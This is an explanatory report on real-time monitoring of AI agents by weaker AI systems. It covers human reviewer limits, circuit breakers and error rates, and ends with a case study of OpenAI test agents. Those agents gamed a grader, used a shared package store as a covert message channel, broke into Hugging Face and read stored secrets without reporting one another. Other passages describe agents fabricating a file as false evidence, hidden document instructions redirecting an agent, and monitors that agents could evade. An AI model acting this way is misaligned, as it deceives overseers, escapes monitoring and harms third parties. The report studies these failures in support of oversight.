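# Using Weaker AI Systems to Monitor Stronger AI Agents in Real Time

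## What real-time AI monitoring of AI agents is and why it is proposed

In real-time AI monitoring of AI agents, automated systems, many of them AI models, watch agents as they work and interrupt them when their activity looks dangerous. Agents are AI systems that not only produce text but also take actions through tools, such as running code or making payments. They are now too numerous and too fast for people to follow. One proposal is to monitor them with less capable AI systems, on the grounds that these are cheaper to run and easier to trust.

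A company might use several hundred AI agents to handle its purchasing. The agents request quotes, pass tasks to one another and place orders, and together they send ten messages a second. A supervisor who takes five seconds to read a message can read only one in fifty, and a single message often makes sense only alongside the dozen that led up to it. This example is hypothetical, but the volume is plausible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes roughly 1,200 agents that sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files within days.

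### Agents, monitors and overseers

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that runs a loop in which a model plans a step, acts on its environment with its tools, observes the result and plans again. A coding assistant that writes a program, runs it, reads the error and tries something else is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that answers a question once is not. Agents form a population when they can affect what the others do or know. They can do so through direct messages, but a shared calendar or codebase is enough, so agents that nobody meant to connect may still belong to the same population.

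A monitor is an AI system or program that examines what agents do and scores how dangerous their actions look. A weaker monitor has less general capability than the agents it watches. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common to use a large language model as the monitor and to give it the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text is useful to a monitor because it may contain things that training has discouraged the model from showing in its answers, including an intention to misbehave. An overseer is a person with the authority to review alarms and to stop or restart agents.

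Two error rates describe how well a monitor works. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 8 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%, and its false-alarm rate is 20 out of 990, or about 2%. A monitor that flags more readily misses fewer harmful actions but raises more false alarms.

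### Judging an action and watching a population

People use "monitoring" for two jobs that need different data. One is judging a single agent's action, which means reading a command and the reasoning behind it and deciding whether it should go ahead. The other is watching a whole population of agents for systemic risk, the risk that their interactions harm a system in ways that no single agent's behaviour would reveal.

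*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a review of the field by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, distinguishes four things overseers can examine: a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), its chain of thought, its external actions, and the communication between agents. The first three each concern a single agent, but communication involves several, so a monitor that sees only one agent's record will miss most of it.

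Reid and colleagues recount an episode from mid-2025 that shows the difference. Four agents were organising an event together, each with its own computer, email and persistent memory. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. When o3 asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name made it look like an export of the list. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The search lasted four days and took more than eight hours of each agent's time, although people repeatedly told the agents that there was no list.

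A monitor judging these actions one at a time would have found little to object to, since creating an empty file and looking for a contact list are both harmless. The warning sign was that a claim from an unsourced file spread through the whole group, and only a monitor that followed both the shared files and the chat could have seen that. The damage here was wasted time, but the same pattern could do much more damage among agents that move money.

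### The proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety*

In December 2025, Google DeepMind published a detailed plan for monitoring populations of agents, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The plan starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any task that people routinely perform, will first arrive as a network of narrower agents that combine their skills. In the paper's example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, another runs the analysis, and an orchestrating agent assembles a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Testing each agent separately would then reveal little about what the group can do.

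Their remedy is to let agents deal with one another inside a controlled market with monitored gates to the outside world. Four layers of defence protect the market: its own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and outside regulation. No layer has to be perfect, but the layers must fail for different reasons, because a shared weakness would let them all fail at once.

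Automated systems would continuously track interactions, transactions, dependencies and flows of information. They would look for agents that many others depend on, computing power concentrated in a few places, and channels that agents could use to collude. From these data they would compute risk indicators, whose changes are meant to warn of systemic harm. When an indicator passed its limit, a circuit breaker would automatically slow or halt activity in tiers. A mild response would raise the cost of transactions or cap the rate at which particular agents can call a service. The most severe would pause all non-essential activity. Tomašev and colleagues think that some automated systems may need the power to stop agents without waiting for a person, because only such systems can react fast enough. The researchers also ask for safe ways to resume activity if a stop proves unwarranted. Several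 independent bodies of trained human overseers would have the authority to investigate and intervene.

In its only sentence on weaker monitors, the paper says it "may be possible" to have weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, but it calls for more work on the safety implications as the stronger systems, or collectives of agents, approach AGI. Other passages give more reasons for doubt. AI judges that decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract would themselves need protection against manipulation, and should come from independent bodies. Agents are likely to learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so the limits should change and remain hidden. A highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its outputs. Powerful people, or the agents themselves, could also capture the central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. The paper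 acknowledges that much of the framework still has to be developed.

Real-time monitoring is already in use, but often with strong monitors, so choosing a weaker one needs justification. As of December 2026, one frontier agent, meaning one of the most capable available, typically monitors another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and notes that developers often build those monitors from their own internal models. UK AISI added real-time monitoring to its own tests after agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

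### The argument in four premises

The argument for using weaker AI systems to monitor stronger agents in real time has four premises. The first two are that agents interact faster than people can follow and that some harms appear only in those interactions. These are reasons to automate monitoring. The other two are reasons to give the job to a weaker system: it can recognise danger that it could not itself produce, and it is easier to trust than a strong one. Someone could accept that monitoring must be automatic and still want the strongest available model to do it.

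Speed is the least contested reason for using AI monitors. Reid and colleagues observe that a failure can cascade through a group of agents faster than a person can intervene. They also describe how high volume leads reviewers to over-trust automated outputs, and how repeated approval requests wear down their attention until they approve by reflex. In time, reviewers may lose the knowledge that the review requires. These problems can develop long before reviewers miss a particular failure. However, in industry consultations in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues also found that organisations rarely design agents to coordinate with one another, so many may not yet have groups of agents that act too fast for people to follow.

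On harms that arise between agents, an earlier report from the same institute gives the standard formulation: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, identify six ways in which interaction goes wrong even when a single organisation controls every agent:

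- One agent's errors spread through the network and grow stronger on the way.
- Agents misread messages, lose information or fall into conversational loops.
- Agents built on similar models fail together on the same input.
- Agents reinforce one another's mistakes when they should be checking them.
- An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another knows or wants.
- Each agent pursues a sensible objective and the group does badly.

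Tomašev and colleagues add a case in which there are no messages to read. Pricing algorithms can learn to hold prices above the competitive level just by observing the market. But knowing that a harm exists only at the level of the system is not enough to determine what to measure, and the field has no established standards for deciding.

The idea that a weaker system can recognise danger relies on recognising a harmful act being easier than carrying it out. A night guard who could never open a safe can still see that a stranger is drilling into one. This asymmetry should be greatest where the monitor can read the agent's reasoning, because a plan stated in words is easier to recognise than one the monitor has to infer from a string of commands. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitoring the chain of thought outperforms monitoring actions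 alone in practical settings, and that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The OpenAI result supports the premise only in part, because it shows that giving a monitor more to read helps but leaves open how much less capable than the agent the monitor can be. The larger worry is that the asymmetry may not last, since Taylor and colleagues report from tests of frontier models that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they anticipated.

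Trusting a monitor here means being confident that it will not deceive the people who rely on it or side with the agents it watches. A less capable model should be worse at planning and concealing a deception. Its test results should also be more informative. UK AISI notes that the most capable models are getting better at spotting a test and can act differently during it, which makes a strong model's good results harder to interpret. These reasons do not establish that a given weak model is trustworthy, and monika_j and Hobbhahn treat a monitor's trustworthiness as a claim that independent evaluators should test, separately from its ability to detect misbehaviour.

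The main objection to the trust premise is that honest monitors can still fail together: a fleet that shares a foundation model, the large general model underneath, also shares a blind spot, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Standard statistics show why more copies do not help. Suppose that each monitor's score carries a random error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two monitors have correlation r. The average of N scores then has an error variance of

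σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

As N grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving r × σ². With r at 0.3, the error variance of a thousand monitors is still about 30% of that of a single monitor. The paper therefore recommends building monitors on different models.

The paper also raises a doubt that would remain even if all four premises held. In its mathematical model, AI that works on detection and response reduces ordinary, reversible losses, but not the rare failures that are both systemic and irreversible. Only prevention, such as removing dangerous capabilities in advance or committing to hard limits, reduces those. This is a theorem about a model, so how far it applies to actual agents depends on how well the model describes them. A monitor that holds an action until approving it also doesn't fit clearly into either detection or prevention. Still, the result is a good reason not to let monitoring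 replace limits on what agents can do.

### The monitoring loop

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as the use of automated systems that track agents' behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and either halt execution or escalate to a person. The system repeats these checks as the agent works. For example, if a purchasing agent is about to change a supplier's bank details and pay an invoice into the new account, the system could flag the change and either stop the agent or refer the decision to a person.

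The system first records the proposed payment, the message that prompted it, the agent's reasoning text and an identifier for the running copy of the agent. Reid and colleagues want each copy to have its own identifier because investigators otherwise cannot tell which of several identical copies acted. To protect the log, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a ledger that accepts only additions and links its entries cryptographically, which makes tampering hard to hide.

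Next, the monitor scores the record. It might return 83 on a scale from 0 to 100 because the request came from another agent rather than the supplier. Meanwhile, a separate program may compute an indicator for the whole population of agents, such as how many have changed bank details in the past hour.

The system then compares the score with a threshold. At a threshold of 80 the payment raises an alarm, and at 90 it goes through. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many false alarms to accept in return for fewer misses.

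After an alarm, the system can block the payment, replace it with a safer action, such as asking the supplier to confirm the change, or hold it for closer review. If the population indicator has passed its limit, the response applies to the group, for instance by slowing every change to bank details. Under blocking monitoring, the payment waits until the monitor has approved it, whereas after-the-fact monitoring reviews it seconds to hours later, when the money may be gone. Partnership on AI counts financial transfers among the actions that cannot be undone.

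The alarm finally reaches an overseer, who judges whether it was right and whether activity can resume. Reid and colleagues would give reviewers the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back actions that have not yet taken effect. Partnership on AI cautions that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated system may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures. For that reason, Reid and colleagues propose a maximum review load for each person. If alarms exceed that limit, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

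## Deciding what people can still check themselves

An organisation that wants people to stay in charge of its agents needs to know which decisions people can make. They are limited by reaction time, volume and attention. Some events are over before a person can respond. Others are slow enough but too numerous for the available staff, and some get past a reviewer who has time but has stopped looking closely. Hiring more reviewers solves only the shortage of staff, so it helps to find out which limit applies before deciding what to automate.

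### Reaction time

The best evidence on reaction time comes from stock markets, where computers have long traded faster than people can follow. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched stock prices on several exchanges between 2006 and 2011 for abrupt moves, in which the price ticked at least ten times in one direction without reversing and changed by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, about a dozen per trading day. The two they illustrate lasted 25 milliseconds each. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least about one second to notice a cue and physically react.

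Johnson and colleagues interpret the shortest events as the work of machines alone. Events longer than a second fit a power law, in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The fit broke down once they included shorter events, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. But they acknowledge that other explanations are possible, and that ruling them out may require data on who made the trades, which prices do not show.

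Later work disputes the cause. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,529 similar events from 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order that a person could have placed moved the price by at least 0.5%. The study's timestamps were accurate only to the second, but *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) used much finer data and found the same kind of event in 2014 and 2021. The gap between buying and selling prices widened before these events, which suggests the market was briefly short of standing orders. If so, it matters little whether a person or a program placed the order that set off the move.

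The durations matter more for oversight than the dispute over cause, because nobody could have stopped a 25-millisecond crash in time, whatever started it. The data cannot show what share of dangerous market moves are too fast for people to respond to, since the search left out everything longer than 1.5 seconds.

Slower events can also be too fast for people to check. *Quantifying instabilities risks in subsecond algorithmic trading*, published by the UK government, argues that a person with a big enough stop button could in principle halt a wave of selling that lasted only a few seconds. That person would have time to press the button but hardly any to decide whether to press it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) noted that operators of industrial plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls, to get a feel for what the process was doing.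 Bainbridge concluded that people can handle a shutdown if the process can be left for several minutes while they work out what is wrong, but that the response must be automatic if the process fails within seconds. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, the plant should not be built.

Judging an agent's action therefore takes a person much longer than a reflex. In an experiment on approval prompts, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found median decision times of 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much information the reviewer saw. An agent that copies a file to an outside address and deletes the original within ten seconds is far slower than a trading program, but still too fast for a person to check unless something delays the action.

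### Volume

Suppose that 1,200 agents, about as many as METR described, each take one consequential action a minute. Together they take 72,000 an hour. A reviewer who spends a minute on each can check 60 an hour, so checking them all takes 1,200 reviewers, one for every agent. Covering the whole day in eight-hour shifts takes 3,600, before anyone has a break or a day off. The general formula is

reviewers needed = agents × consequential actions per agent per minute × minutes per review.

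Even with fast reviews, the example needs hundreds of reviewers at any moment. It needs about 330 at the 16-second median that Hossain and colleagues recorded for the prompt with the least detail, and about 770 at 39 seconds, with a full log to read.

The formula counts only consequential actions, but these are becoming a larger part of what agents do. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that tools for acting directly, such as those that edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

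One response is to check a random sample of actions. Twenty reviewers could look at one action in sixty, so they would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a single harmful action. If a fault recurred a hundred times, they would have about an 81% chance of seeing it at least once. Random sampling therefore suits recurring faults in work that can be corrected later, but it is nearly useless against a single theft.

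A monitor that reads everything leaves people with less to check, but still leaves them some. If it flagged one action in a hundred in the example, it would raise 720 alarms an hour, enough to occupy twelve reviewers if each alarm took a minute. Many would take longer. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. They add that reviewing an agent's compliance decision at a bank takes expertise in the subject as well as skill at sorting alerts.

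### Attention

The largest direct comparison of human and automatic review comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Many such tools have by default asked the user to approve each risky command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why Anthropic decided to replace most of those prompts with a classifier, an automated check that allows or blocks each action.

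Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but nobody told them which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

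In this setting, human testers were a poor second check on the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, while it blocked 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone.

Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation is the obvious explanation, but it is unclear how much of the drop it accounts for, since testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have differed from the rest. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

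There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human oversight. The testers had no code of their own to lose. The experiment tested only single commands that looked bad by themselves, not sequences of harmless steps that add up to harm. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product to justify making it the default. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work the testers or the classifier would have stopped. The company's other evidence also favors the classifier but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

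In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

People did considerably better in two smaller experiments. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny twelve actions each, half of them harmful. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers denied 45% of the harmful ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 20.1 percentage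 points less of this overreach than deciding on each action individually did, and 14.5 points less than automated review. People who decided on each action did about as well as the automated reviewer.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's. In both small experiments the sessions were short and at least a third of the actions were bad, so participants had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of routine ones, which is closer to what an overseer of real agents would face. Yan's task also gave people an advantage, because whether an action exceeds a request depends partly on what the user wanted.

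Anthropic's usage data suggest that human review still works for plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often, describe a purpose in ordinary language and appear before the work has started. A rejection shows that the user has formed an opinion of the plan, but not necessarily that they have caught a danger, since they may prefer another approach.

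Unclear approval prompts make it harder for people to check an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

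### Better tools for people, or a monitor in their place

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of agents is wearing down the people who oversee them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer." Like Reid and colleagues, they describe people who approve by reflex and gradually lose skill. They add that the agents may get worse too. If developers train on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and later agents will produce more of them.

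Bainbridge observed that automating a plant leaves its operators with the tasks the designer could not automate, while depriving them of the practice those tasks require. Even highly motivated people can stay attentive for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. They also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it was installed because it decides faster and uses more information than they can. At best, they can judge whether its decisions seem acceptable overall.

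Research on automation supports Mitchell and colleagues' claims about attention and lost skill, and Anthropic's falling catch rate fits them. The other half of their argument, a feedback loop through training, is plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate it.

They propose designing agents around what overseers need. Reviewers might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or examine a finished batch of related changes instead of approving each step. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. To check whether reviewers are still paying attention, managers could plant known errors and give anyone who misses them a break or more training. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind. But Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust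 it, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better display can achieve. In one of their examples, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the contents came from. The researchers compared four displays, each seen by 20 volunteers:

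| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

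Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from organising it was uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval that included zero. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful actions, and each decision took twice as long as with the simplest display. Better tools ease the attention problem but worsen the volume problem, because in the example of 1,200 agents, moving from the simplest display to the best would double the number of reviewers needed.

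A monitor can handle the volume, but it recreates Bainbridge's problem for the people who review its flags. They see only the flagged cases, so they lose touch with ordinary activity and may not notice if the monitor stops working. The evidence favours using a monitor for routine actions and giving people the better tools for the few decisions they still make. This is compatible with Mitchell and colleagues' position, since their own proposals include automated checks. The display that worked best for Hossain and colleagues also depended on an automated system that traced where each file's contents came from, so a reviewer never sees a violation that the system misses.

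Checking plans also takes both a person and a monitor. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions. A person can decide whether a plan is acceptable, but a monitor then has to check thousands of actions against it.

### Sorting decisions by stakes, reversibility and time

Partnership on AI names three factors that determine how much real-time checking an agent needs. The first is stakes, or how serious a failure would be. Handling financial data or altering critical code ranks high, while scheduling and summarising rank low. The second is reversibility, or how easily someone can correct the action afterwards. Sending a message and deleting data count as irreversible, but work in an isolated test environment can be undone. The third is affordances, or what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping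 memories between sessions. Agents with more affordances fail in subtler ways and need checks at more points.

Stakes and reversibility show which decisions deserve a person's attention, but not whether a person can make them in time. Adding Bainbridge's question about the time available gives a rule for assigning each kind of action:

| Stakes | Can it be undone? | Time for a person to judge? | Who checks it |
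|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Either | A monitor reviews it afterwards, and people check a sample |
| Low | No | Either | A monitor approves it before it takes effect |
| High | Yes | Either | A monitor approves it first, and a person reviews it while it can still be undone |
| High | No | Yes | A monitor screens it, and a person decides with the relevant history in view |
| High | No | No | An automatic check blocks it by default, or the agent does not get that power |

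"Time to judge" should mean the minutes a reviewer needs to understand the case, not the second it takes to press a button. If the organisation can delay an action without much harm, it can give the reviewer that time. A supplier payment can usually wait ten minutes, but a response to an ongoing attack may not be able to.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, despite finding that reviewers catch little. That advice makes sense only if reviewers see those changes separately from routine prompts, rather than after fifty of them in a row.

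The organisation should also settle the categories before the agents start. In Yan's experiment, participants could set each standing rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them one at a time, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under those rules. An overseer who marks everything important as "ask" will end up in the same position.

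Classifying actions by tool alone is too crude. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of software practitioners, recommends showing in each prompt whether the action can be undone, because two actions of the same type can differ greatly in risk. In the invoice example, sending a file to an approved auditor looks low-stakes until someone traces the file's contents, so the stakes have to be judged over the whole sequence of actions. This again requires an automated record of the earlier actions.

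Finally, the organisation has to check that it has enough reviewers. If one in a thousand of the 72,000 hourly actions needs a human decision, people must make 72 decisions an hour. At five minutes per decision, each reviewer can make twelve an hour, so the organisation needs six reviewers. If it has only two, it must restrict what the agents can do, slow them down or accept that a monitor will make most of those decisions.

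## A case to plan against: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found one another and began to cooperate. About 700 of those then joined the attack, which no person directed. The alert that led OpenAI to stop them came eight days after the break-in.

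Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026, a technical report by OpenAI and an independent investigation by METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. The investigators examined about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of activity on that board between 7 and 13 July. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. Almost all the evidence about events outside that week comes from OpenAI.

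### From the first message to the alert

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known software weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, some with enough budget to run for days. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which are probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass and discovered they could leave one another notes in a shared store of software packages.

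Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden string without solving the task. But they wrongly expected the grader to also check how they had obtained it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since first message |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posts the first message on the main board, asking for help | 8 July, about 23:00 | – |
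| 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages | 9 July, about 02:00 | 3 hours |
| A new agent arrives and begins to coordinate the others | 9 July, about 09:00 | 10 hours |
| An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 35 hours |
| Agents extract the first internal data from Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | 54 hours |
| Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 65 hours |
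| Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents | 13 July | 4 to 5 days |
| A security tool alerts OpenAI | 19 July, 12:03 | 10 days 13 hours |
| OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | 19 July, 17:37 | 10 days 19 hours |

OpenAI dates the first write to the board to 16:01 on 8 July, which would lengthen every interval by seven hours.

The longest delay was in detection. OpenAI's alert came 8 days and 7 hours after the first data left Hugging Face, and about six days after the attack had ended. The alert was about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had meanwhile found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role a day later.

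Until the break-in, people had hours or days in which to act. Even hourly reviews after the fact would have been fast enough, giving OpenAI more than fifty chances to notice the board before any data left Hugging Face. The volume was also manageable at first. At five seconds a message, one person could have read the first 1,188 messages in about 100 minutes, but reading all 70,000 or so messages and files at that pace would have taken 97 hours.

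Speed mattered much more after the alert. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. During that time, agents that had started attacking OpenAI's own research systems read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a computing cluster.

### What changed across the population

Several quantities describing the whole group of agents changed before the break-in. The last column gives the time from each change to 04:38 on 11 July, when the first data left Hugging Face.

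| Quantity | What happened | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the shared service | Agent traffic made the package store fail late on 4 July | About 6 days |
| Number of connected agents | 53 after three hours, 76 after six, about 1,200 by 13 July | About 2 days |
| Message rate | About 400 an hour in the first three hours, with a peak on 11 July | About 2 days |
| One agent's share of all assignments | About 20% on 9 July, falling to about 5% by 11 July | Under 2 days |
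| Division of labour | By 10 July, most messages concerned joint projects to trick the grader | About 1 day |
| Share of the board's agents taking part in the attack | Rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July | None |

The number of connected agents is the easiest to interpret. It should have been zero, so an operator could have seen that something was wrong without knowing what the agents were discussing. By contrast, the share of agents taking part in the attack jumped only after one of them had shown that it could extract data, so it would have measured the damage without giving any warning.

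The share of assignments that come from a single agent is harder to use as a warning sign. The coordinator that arrived on 9 July handed out hundreds of jobs, and many recipients passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled, nine had received work that traced back to it. But its share fell as the attack approached because other coordinators took over, so an alarm based on one dominant agent would have been least likely to go off when the group was most dangerous. METR also considers these percentages uncertain because they combine two ways of counting assignments.

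Load on the shared service was the earliest sign, and the only one of these changes that prompted a response at the time. It was also the least specific, since a busy service can fail for many innocent reasons. The outage happened while agents were using an earlier message board, which OpenAI wiped when it rebuilt the service. The outage was therefore a warning sign of the behaviour in general, and it came four days before the agents in this attack began to organise.

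Simple counts of writes to the store would have clearly shown the later activity. Agents split files into many small pieces, so the messages and files on the main board took up about 1.2 million entries. The same part of the store held another 18.8 million entries, and on a first inspection fewer than 5% of those looked like ordinary use. This is a problem for any monitor that learns what is normal from recent traffic, because most of the recent traffic here was misuse.

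Changes in the number of running agents also affected the totals. The board grew partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. Activity fell on 12 July because many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators could not determine why. Someone watching only the totals could have mistaken that fall for a return to safety.

### What a single transcript could show

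A monitor that read transcripts one at a time would have missed much of this, partly because the agents' projects outlasted individual runs. The agent that started the board passed its notes to the later coordinator, which had the same task and a much larger budget. No single transcript contained the whole sequence of events involving the Hugging Face credentials. The search began with one agent's request on 9 July, another agent found credentials a day later, and hundreds used the resulting access on 11 July.

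Some actions also made sense only in relation to the group. Several agents deliberately risked wrecking their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. A monitor that saw only one agent's actions might mistake a wrecked task for an ordinary crash, because the benefit would appear in other agents' work.

The messages were terse. In the first, an agent named a task and a bug, stated in two words why the bug was useless, and asked for ideas. METR found such messages hard to interpret out of context. Other agents often seemed to understand them at once, possibly because these agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A weaker monitor built on a different model might not have that advantage.

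Still, individual transcripts contained warning signs. One agent described the package store in its reasoning as "a covert mailbox among agents", and many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A monitor that read any of these passages could have raised an alarm. It would have had more trouble telling whether it had found one curious agent or a group of hundreds, which matters when deciding whether to stop an entire evaluation.

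OpenAI also could not rely on the agents to report one another. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did.

According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security data and detected the break-in from correlations among the signals. The attack consisted of many thousands of small actions from short-lived environments, so checking each one separately would probably have worked less well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also credits the company's own AI with much of the detection. But Hugging Face's job was easier in one respect, because it was looking for an intruder in its production systems, while OpenAI would have had to pick out unauthorised hacking by agents it had told to hack.

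### OpenAI's test of its own monitors

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chain of thought. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do without them.

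OpenAI later tested its monitors on records of the incident. It concluded that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems." In preliminary tests, a separate reviewer that checks individual actions also flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

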